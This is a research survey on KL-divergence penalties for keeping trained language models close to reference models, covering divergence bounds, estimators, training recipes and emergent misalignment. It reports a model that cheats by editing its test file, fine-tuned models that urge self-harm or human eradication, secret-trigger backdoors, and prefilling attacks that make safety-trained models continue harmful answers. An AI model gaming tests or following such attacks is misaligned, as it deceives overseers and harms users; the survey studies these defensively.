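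In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) study a different kind of imitator, a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for number puzzles. They then trained the model to pass an automatic test, which it could cheat by editing the test file. The resulting policy cheated more than 96% of the time with KL penalties of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 towards the fine-tuned model.

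This result is weaker evidence about imitation than it appears, because 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. If the fine-tuned model cheated equally often, a policy could always cheat while diverging from it by 2.3 nats. In the objective as written, the penalty of 0.01 per nat would then reduce the reward by 0.023, while passing the test adds 1. Even a perfect copy of o4-mini's behaviour would therefore have given almost no protection.

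Their alternative compares the policy's outputs directly with the demonstrations. A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the two. The method multiplies the policy's reward for passing the test by the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. Cheating rose briefly early in training, then fell to 1%, and the share of puzzles actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. The method has no guarantee like the ones in this section, and it depends on the discriminator detecting the relevant difference.

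### Whether ideal induction describes neural networks

No language model performs Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute exactly. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is the main limitation of their negative result. They reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about systems that become more careful and open-minded. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) add that several papers from 2024 and 2025 found a bias towards simplicity in large neural networks.

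A bias towards simplicity supports only part of the proof. The theorem also requires every program to keep a minimum weight, including programs that run a very long search for the best policy. A neural network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and ordinary training does not guarantee this minimum. The theorem's exact formula may therefore have little relevance to real language models.

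The coin example does not depend on any of this. Any model that gives some probability to actions its human sources would never take has the same gap, and developers cannot measure that gap well in situations where they have no human data.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy uses a different reference model, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator also maintains a weighted set of models of the person. It ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. Unless the remaining models agree, these probabilities sum to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

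Call these reduced probabilities ν. If the true model of the person starts with weight w, it stays in the retained set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, ν is never higher than the person's own probability for any action. Making the denominator of the likelihood ratio smaller can only increase the divergence, so

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖ν)

A policy that stays within a given budget of this imitator therefore also stays within that budget of the person. If the person would never take an action, the imitator ν gives it zero probability, so no policy with a finite budget can take it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

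This guarantee sometimes prevents the policy from acting. If the probabilities in ν add up to 0.6, every policy that always acts has a divergence from ν of at least log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. The policy must therefore be able to stop and ask for help when acting would exceed its budget.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the imitator with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of the agent, with α set to 10^−14. At one point the true probability of a particular choice was 0.22, but the retained models gave values from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest of these, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of client requests.

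The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over unlimited time, is also provably finite, so requests for help can continue forever but must become rarer. The proven bound on this sum is extremely loose because it grows with 1/α³. If all the models in the travel example start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10^50, compared with a few hundred actual requests.

Two assumptions are difficult to satisfy in practice. The set of models must contain an exact model of the person, and α must be well below that model's starting weight, which nobody knows. The method also takes far too much computation to run with a rich set of models, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They suggest an ensemble of trained models might be a first step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

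Keeping a policy close to what a person would do also limits how far it can surpass people. Commenters on the online forum LessWrong objected that the plan proposed by Cohen and colleagues works only until someone wants an AI to do what no person can. One noted that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if some of the steps towards it are ones they would never take. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method aims for safe and moderately superhuman performance, not the best possible.

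Another reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, so that the text must look normal at every scale. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between full texts. The extra penalty would therefore rule out no additional behavior unless the summaries had a smaller KL budget or a better reference model.

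### Later methods that defer or abstain

Ebtekar and Cohen drop the KL budget and make the agent averse to new situations. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, a new scheme can raise the agent's reward only slightly, but the agent thinks the scheme could lead to −L. If its predicted average reward falls to −1, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. With L = 1,000 and ordinary rewards near 1, a 0.2% predicted chance of receiving −L forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

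An ideal Bayesian predictor cannot rule out that everything changes after a simple new event. This weakens the KL budget, but in this design it leads the agent to avoid causing such an event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so, and that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. Their agent still relies on idealised induction, so developers cannot use it directly.

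In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too far, by a chosen measure of distance, from any it has seen. The method doesn't use Bayesian induction. They prove that both the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of requests approach zero, assuming that what it learns in one situation carries over to nearby ones. In a space of n dimensions, the average shortfall shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. With n = 10, a million steps reduce it by less than half, and a useful description of a conversation would probably need many more dimensions.

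*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents the closest method that works with existing language models. The method draws a response from one of k models at random. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. For any harmful event, the probability of harm is at most R times the average probability of harm for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

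Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and R is 100. The method then gives no answer 37% of the time, and if the safest models have an average risk of one in a million, the method's risk is at most one in 10,000. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may differ too much in the probabilities they assign to whole responses, which would make refusals much more common.

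## Measuring the divergence over tokens and prompts

The bounds on reward and harm use the KL divergence between two distributions over complete responses. Training software usually logs an average of sampled log ratios over the training prompts instead, often expressed per token. A developer who wants to apply a theorem has to convert this average into the divergence over complete responses, which can be very large even when the logged number is small.

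### From tokens to complete responses

Because token probabilities multiply, the log of a response's likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per token:

log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = Σ_t log[ π(y_t|x,y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x,y_<t) ]

Here y_<t is the text before token t. Averaging the left-hand side under π gives the KL divergence between the two models. On the right-hand side, hold the earlier text fixed and average over the next token. This gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over the earlier text as well gives the chain rule, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state as

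KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(·|x,y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x,y_<t) ) ]

At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 10 nats. A policy could spread those 10 nats evenly, as a slight change of style, or it could leave 999 tokens unchanged and always choose one token that the reference model would choose once in 22,026 times.

Converting nats per token to nats per response also depends on how the software averages. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a total log ratio of 10 nats, and another has 9,900 tokens and a total of 0. The average per response is 5 nats. If the software averages within each response first, it reports 0.05 nats per token, and multiplying that by the average length of 5,000 tokens gives 250 nats.

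Length matters most for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work through a computer's command line, with up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per run. If the model wrote all of those tokens, 0.01 nats per token would add up to 655 nats, and staying within 10 nats would require an average of about 0.00015 nats per token. Text returned by the tools adds nothing to the divergence, because the environment produces it in the same way for either model. A per-token figure that gives a useful limit for a short chatbot answer may therefore give no useful limit for an agent. Halving that figure does not help if the run becomes twice as long, as in the experiment with longer teacher conversations.

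### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so developers estimate the divergence from responses sampled from the aligned policy. Three common estimators use only the likelihood ratio L of each sampled response or token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that OpenAI used one of them, K1, to align InstructGPT and DeepSeek used another, K3, in DeepSeekMath. The table applies the three estimators to the three-response example at λ = 1, where the true divergence is 0.49 nats.

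| Estimator | Formula | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | log L | −0.28 | 0.72 | 4.72 | 0.49 | 1.56 |
| K2 | ½(log L)² | 0.04 | 0.26 | 11.16 | 1.34 | 3.50 |
| K3 | 1/L − 1 + log L | 0.04 | 0.21 | 3.73 | 0.49 | 1.16 |

K1 is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples is the true divergence, but individual values can be negative. Ten draws from this policy miss the third response 30% of the time, and in those cases the K1 estimate averages −0.05 nats, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. K2 is biased and accurate only when the two models are close. K3 adds 1/L − 1 to K1. This extra term averages zero under the policy and keeps every value at or above zero. In this example, it also reduces the variance.

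K3 can be much worse than K1 when training has made some responses far less likely without eliminating them. If the policy then produces one, 1/L is enormous. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured this on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with DPO to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the K1 estimate averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3's largest errors came from negative reviews, which the original model had often written and the fine-tuned model rarely did. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's low average to numerical instability, but missing a few rare, enormous values would also lower it.

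They recommend a fourth method, which samples the response but calculates the exact KL divergence between the next-token distributions at each position. The model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so this adds little computation. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is no higher than K1's. In the same test, its standard deviation was 0.11.

All of these methods need samples from the policy itself. According to the documentation for one K3 function, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. This problem arises in asynchronous training, where one set of machines generates responses while another updates the model, so the responses come from a slightly older policy. To correct the estimate, one can weight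 each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. But for long responses, that weight is a product of thousands of factors and can vary enormously.

### Rare changes that a sample misses

Suppose training raises the probability of some behaviour from one in ten billion to one in ten thousand. A system that answers a million prompts a day would go from showing the behaviour about once every 27 years to showing it 100 times a day. The change adds only about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence.

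A sample of 1,000 responses has a less than 10% chance of containing the behaviour. If the behaviour is absent, the K1 average includes nothing for it. If it appears once, it adds 0.014 nats to the average, about ten times its true contribution. Even that would be hard to notice, because with the K1 standard deviation in the table, 1,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.05 nats, nearly 40 times the true contribution.

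The exact per-token method helps only in part, because it can detect a rise in the probability of the behaviour's opening token even if no sampled response includes that token, but it misses changes that occur only after text that no sampled response contains. In either case, 0.001 nats is too small to distinguish from harmless changes elsewhere. Even a perfect measurement of KL would not fix this, so the problem is mainly with KL itself.

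### Averages over prompts

A training run covers many prompts, and developers usually report the average divergence over all of them. A mean of 0.01 nats could come from a divergence of zero on 999 of every 1,000 prompts and 10 nats on the other one. Ten nats is enough to raise the probability of a harm on that prompt from one in a million to 76%. If a developer checks 300 prompts chosen at random, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains no prompt with this high divergence.

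The mean KL still limits the average rate of harm. The right-hand side of the binary-event inequality is convex in p and q, so the inequality also holds when KL, p and q are all averaged over prompts. If p is one in a million and the mean KL is 0.01 nats, at most 0.16% of responses across all prompts can be harmful. The policy just described is within this limit, since 76% harm on one prompt in a thousand is 0.076% overall. But a person who knows which prompt to use gets the harmful response 76% of the time.

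The average also applies only to the mix of prompts it was calculated from. If users send the vulnerable kind of prompt 100 times as often as it appears in training, the mean divergence rises from 0.01 nats to 1 nat, and the limit on average harm rises from 0.16% to 9.5%. If that kind of prompt never appeared in training, the training average provides no limit for it. Training a neural network on one set of prompts can change its behaviour on others, and no penalty applies to those changes.

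Some users also search for prompts that cause harm. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. Under assumptions about how easily text distinguishes the components, the paper proves that some prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a non-zero probability under the model, and that longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. For example, suppose the badly behaved component starts with a weight of one in a billion, and each sentence of a prompt is *e* (about 2.7) times as likely under that component as under the rest. After 21 sentences, the component has more than half of the weight. Reducing a behaviour's probability without eliminating it therefore doesn't protect against a user who can write a long enough prompt.

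### A penalty is not a limit

Each penalty λ corresponds to some divergence budget at the optimum, but a developer who sets λ does not know that budget in advance. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving λ. An unfinished training run may also stop far from the optimum, as the gap between trained models and the reward frontier showed.

Early developers adjusted the penalty during training to reach a chosen divergence. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes the controller from the 2019 work that first applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models. It compared the measured KL with a target and changed λ by up to 2% per update. If KL was at least 20% too high, λ rose by 2%, so doubling it took 35 updates. This pulls the average KL towards the target but allows overshoot. Lambert reports that most later recipes use a small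 fixed λ or none.

A fixed penalty does imply a limit when rewards are bounded. The reference model pays no penalty, so a policy that does at least as well on the penalised objective must satisfy

λ · KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ E_π[r] − E_ref[r]

If every reward lies between −R and R, the right-hand side is at most 2R, so the divergence is at most 2R/λ. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for the optimal policy. With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats averaged over prompts, which is far too high to rule out rare harms.

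Even this limit requires code that applies the intended penalty, and Tang and Munos found that several widely used implementations do not. Training software changes a model's parameters by following the gradient of a quantity called the loss. One way to code the penalty is to add K1 to the loss and let the software differentiate it. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of log L is the gradient of log π(y|x), and its average under the policy is

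Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Differentiating K1 gives a penalty that has no effect on average and only adds noise. Differentiating K3 restrains the policy, but for a single choice it follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). Training then moves toward the reversed-KL optimum described earlier instead of the tilted policy. K2 gives the correct gradient for a single choice, although it is a biased estimate of the divergence. None of the three gives the correct gradient for whole responses when the software differentiates each token's term separately, because an early token also affects how far the models diverge later.

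Subtracting λ times K1 from the reward, without differentiating the K1 term, gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested four arrangements by training two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every penalty tested. K3 in the loss, the usual arrangement in GRPO, was stable. K1 in the reward was also stable and gave better results. At λ = 0.05, Qwen scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions unlike its training data.

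### How offline training can reach infinite divergence

DPO is an offline method, meaning it draws no new responses from the policy during training. Such methods are derived from the same penalised objective as reinforcement learning, but Song and colleagues prove that they can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence from the reference policy.

Their proof uses three possible responses, of which the reference model produces only two. Suppose λ = 0.1 and DPO's implied reward, λ log L, is 0.01 too low for both of the responses the reference model produces. Each then has exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its correct probability. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the third response gets the other 9.5%. That response has zero probability under the reference model, so the KL divergence is infinite. The data contain no examples of it, so this misplaced probability barely affects the training loss.

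For real language models, the divergence is finite but can be very large. If the third response had a reference probability of exp(−500), it would add about 47 nats. In online training, the policy would start to produce this response, and the penalty would then include its very large likelihood ratio. Online training can therefore keep the divergence below 2R/λ when rewards are bounded. Song and colleagues note that developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, which keeps them bounded.

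They also proposed HyPO, which combines DPO with a KL penalty on fresh responses from the current policy. Those responses need no human labels. The table compares the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
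| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model diverged by at least 1.3 nats per token. A divergence of 69 nats is enough to make a one-in-10²⁹ event certain. HyPO reduced the divergence to 27 nats and improved the summaries, but that is still too much for a useful limit on rare harms.

### Which recent recipes keep the KL term

Recipes published in 2025 and 2026 differ widely on whether to penalise divergence from a reference model, especially for agents and for reasoning models, which write out their working before answering.

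Several recipes have dropped the penalty because it slows learning. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, describes removing it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Ivison and colleagues also set the coefficient to zero. Lambert, who worked on that project, says a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. He adds that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no KL penalty or reference policy. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a more recent recipe for command-line agents, also trains without the penalty. Lambert's explanation is partly that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which leaves less overoptimisation to prevent.

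Others weaken the penalty for some tasks or during training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. It also corrects K3 for samples from an older policy, which fixes the gradient for each token's divergence. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, starts with a coefficient of 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes the penalty after 80. Without any penalty, entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving early. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising for longer.

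*GUI-Libra* (2026) keeps the penalty when training agents to operate graphical interfaces. Removing it caused a similar loss of entropy and made offline test scores less predictive of success on live tasks. The correlation was 0.63 without the penalty and significantly stronger with it. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that a correctly placed KL penalty also stabilised asynchronous training runs.

Some developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that these resets worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. After a reset, the logged KL measures distance from the latest reference model. Summing the divergences across resets does not bound the distance from the original model, because KL does not satisfy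 the triangle inequality.

Recipes without a KL penalty often control a different distance, the one between the model being trained and the policy that generated its training responses. In agent training, that policy is slightly out of date and runs on software that calculates probabilities slightly differently. Lambert considers this mismatch the main source of instability in long runs. GLM-5's training ignores tokens whose probabilities under the training and sampling software differ by more than a factor of two, and Ivison and colleagues use a similar rule based on total variation. These rules keep each update reliable, but they don't limit how far the model moves from the reference model over hundreds of updates, because the sampling policy is updated along with the model.

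*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the coefficient is zero, the objective makes no reference to the original model. The divergence may still stay moderate. Lambert shows a run without a penalty in which the logged KL rose and then levelled off unevenly, and cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to its starting point. This tendency was observed in experiments and isn't guaranteed, so a developer who wants to apply a divergence bound to such a model has to measure its KL after training.

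## Closeness to the reference and harmful behaviour in trained models

Divergence bounds describe the worst case, while experiments can show what usually happens when training moves a model away from a safe reference or keeps it close. A useful test case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication in response to prompts unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the training task and that does not just reflect a loss of ability. They warn that reported rates depend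 on the questions, the automated judge and the scoring thresholds, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

### A KL penalty during narrow fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. With the KL penalty, the training loss was

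loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL

The cross-entropy measures how poorly the model predicts the training answers. The KL term compares the model's next-token distributions with those of the original safety-trained model on the same examples. λ was 0.1 in the main experiments.

The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions in three formats each, for a total of 24. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

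| Training data | 7B, no penalty | 7B, KL penalty | 32B, no penalty | 32B, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 40.8% | 5.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 35.4% | 2.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 40.8% | 2.9% |

The penalty reduced misalignment by 86% to 100%, but the penalised 7B models still gave misaligned answers about 5 to 28 times as often as the original 7B model, whose rate was only 0.08%. Each figure comes from a single run. For the 7B model trained on legal advice, the paper reports misalignment rates of both 2.2% and 3.0% at the same setting, which gives some idea of the noise.

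The earlier theorems do not predict this improvement, because the penalty covers only the training examples. The penalty is also computed on text from the dataset instead of the policy's own responses, so it does not estimate KL(π‖π_ref) even on those examples. For these models and datasets, applying the penalty on the narrow task also improved behaviour on unrelated questions.

Kaczér and colleagues do not report the divergence on the test questions, but the binary-event inequality gives a lower bound. Raising the rate of misaligned answers from 0.08% to 4.0% requires an average divergence of at least 0.12 nats over the questions, and raising it from 0.08% to 26.3% requires at least 1.3 nats. Emergent misalignment can therefore occur even when the divergence is limited to quite a small value.

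### What the penalty stopped the models from learning

The penalty also made it harder for the models to learn the narrow task. With the 7B model, it cut the rate of misaligned answers within the training domain from 51.6% to 25.7% for code and from 51.7% to 35.8% for medical advice. A high rate here is a sign that the model can still learn from a customer's data. Raising λ to 0.3 eliminated misaligned answers to unrelated questions after medical training, but it also cut bad medical advice to 6.6%. At λ = 0.03, the model gave as much bad medical advice as without a penalty, and 10.3% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The trade-off was better for insecure code. At λ = 0.03, 0.5% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while 50.2% of answers to coding prompts still were.

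To test learning on a harmless task, the researchers created arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. In the easiest altered version, plus and times swap places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from 0% or 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy did not change. On arithmetic with the usual meanings, the penalised model scored 48%, compared with 37% after ordinary fine-tuning.

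The penalty did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 44.6%, slightly above the 41.6% from ordinary fine-tuning. A 3B model trained with reinforcement learning on school mathematics improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, it fell from 66% to 61%.

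Kaczér and colleagues attribute the arithmetic failure to how far the new task is from the model's existing behaviour. That is plausible, but the loss as written would not completely prevent the model from learning such a task. Suppose the correct answer is a single token, and the original model gives it a probability of exp(−10). With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives that answer a probability of about 85%, or 91% if the KL term runs in the opposite direction. The failure may therefore also depend on the number of steps in each answer, the length of training or the way the code scales the penalty.

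Mixing safe examples into the training data avoided much of this drawback. The researchers chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model, and left out refusals. Adding these examples at a rate of 5% reduced misalignment in the 7B model to between 0.3% and 1.5% without preventing it from learning the altered arithmetic. In the 32B model, the KL penalty reduced misalignment more than this method did on three of the four datasets. A penalty on changes in the model's internal activations had almost no effect on misalignment or on what the model learned at any strength tested.

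### Whether the protection lasts

Kaczér and colleagues call the KL defence fragile, citing a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues which found that misalignment generalised again after minimal training without the penalty. According to Soligo and colleagues, emergent misalignment occurs because learning to be misaligned in general is easier than learning to misbehave only on the narrow task. The general solution requires a smaller change in the model's parameters and is more stable. A penalty can keep training away from this solution while it is active, but a later customer or developer can train the model without the penalty, and a divergence measured beforehand does not describe the resulting model.

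Experiments on reversing the effect need careful controls. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length between the datasets explained most of this apparent reversal. When the researchers made the lengths similar while preserving the content, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

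Stopping training early can also prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping before then prevented it while keeping an average of 93% of task performance. Early stopping was less reliable when the training data were closer to the behaviour of concern. After medical fine-tuning, it avoided a spread of untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

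### The return towards the pretrained model

A pretrained model has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. The paper compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and a misaligned model made by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on insecure code. The table gives the average log-probability of complete responses over 400 examples from each dataset.

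| Responses | Instruction-tuned | Pretrained | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | −105.4 | −49.7 | −18.3 |
| Toxic answers | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −95.3 | −81.9 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |

The misaligned model's probabilities for toxic answers are much closer to the pretrained model's than to the instruction-tuned model's. The same is true of harmless answers, so the shift is not specific to harm. The misaligned model's internal activations show a similar shift. They resemble the instruction-tuned model's in early layers but move towards the pretrained model's from about layer 30, on both harmful and harmless text.

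The return is also incomplete. Instruction tuning had concentrated the model's next-token predictions, which lowered their entropy. Across the nine datasets Giordani tested, the misaligned model regained only about 25% to 44% of the lost entropy. Two models that assign similar probabilities to a chosen set of answers may also write different answers themselves.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misaligned and pretrained models question by question. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the harmlessness scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained models' scores. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, so one explains roughly 9% of the variation in the other. Different narrow datasets also produce different patterns of bad answers, whereas the patterns would be nearly the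 same if misaligned models simply returned to their pretrained behaviour. Domingues and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned models could differ greatly in how often they were deceptive, toxic or dangerous, even when their overall rates were almost the same. Erosion of safety training therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

### Which model to stay close to

On harmful requests, staying close to a pretrained model conflicts with staying close to a safety-trained one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pretrained Gemma-7B model gave harmful answers to 85.4% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 2.1% for its safety-trained version. By the binary-event inequality, the two models must be at least 1.8 nats apart on those requests. A policy within 0.1 nats of the pretrained model must still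 give harmful answers to at least about two-thirds of them.

*SafeCOMM* (2025) shows the same reversal in fine-tuned models. It measured the divergence of three models trained on telecommunications data from their unaligned pretrained versions on unsafe prompts. The divergence was high for the first few tokens, then fell quickly. The model furthest from its pretrained version had a smaller training set, which probably kept it closer to the safe model. A larger divergence from the pretrained reference was therefore a sign that more of the safety training had survived.

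An instruction-tuned reference model may also be unsafe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) started from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests. They trained it using GRPO with a safety reward and a KL penalty towards the starting model. Afterwards, the unsafe rate was 15.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, and mathematics accuracy had fallen from 93% to 88%. They did not test GRPO without the KL penalty, so the experiment does not show that the penalty prevented an improvement in safety. They also trained with a safety instruction in the prompt and tested without one, so a divergence measured in training would not have applied to the test prompts.

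Another method in the same study improved safety while staying close to the unsafe model. It tried random changes to the parameters, favoured those that earned more safety reward, and pulled the parameters back towards their starting values. This reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9%, compared with 13.8% for the same method without the pull. Each figure comes from one training run. The result shows that a model can stay close to an unsafe one and still become safer when the reward identifies harm and the limit on distance allows enough change to remove it.

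### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues also found that safety training changed the predictions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B much more at the first few tokens of a response than later on. They measured the change as the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained versions at each token of harmful answers. The safety-trained Llama model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests, and such an opening usually led to a refusal. Forcing the pretrained Gemma model to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful responses from 85.4% to 1.0%.

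Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model continued harmfully 42% of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

Ordinary training leaves this weakness partly because the total KL divergence gives little weight to text that the policy rarely reaches. Suppose a safety-trained model begins a harmful answer once in 1,000 responses. Changing what it writes after that opening by 10 nats then adds only 0.01 nats to its total divergence. A KL penalty would therefore do little to stop the model from learning to recover, but it would also be hard to tell from the total divergence whether the model had learned to. The reward does little to encourage recovery, because reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and few of them contain a harmful opening. Human demonstrations also rarely contain a refusal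 that starts halfway through a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues created such examples by following the start of a harmful answer with a refusal. After fine-tuning on them, the Llama model continued a harmful answer in only 2.8% of cases when given its first five tokens, and in 4.5% when given the first 40. Its win rate on a test of general usefulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

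They tested a separate defence for fine-tuning that limits changes to the early tokens. For each token in the training answer, let ℓ be the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the safety-trained model. The new loss is

−(2/β) · log[ 1 / (1 + ℓ^(−β)) ]

With a larger β, a token's influence on training shrinks sooner as its probability rises. When a token has become e (about 2.7) times as likely, its influence falls to 24% of the usual level if β = 2, but to 95% if β = 0.1. The researchers used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with a harmful rate of at most 1.7%.

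| Fine-tuning data | Harmful rate, ordinary | Harmful rate, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Training to be absolutely obedient | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
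| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

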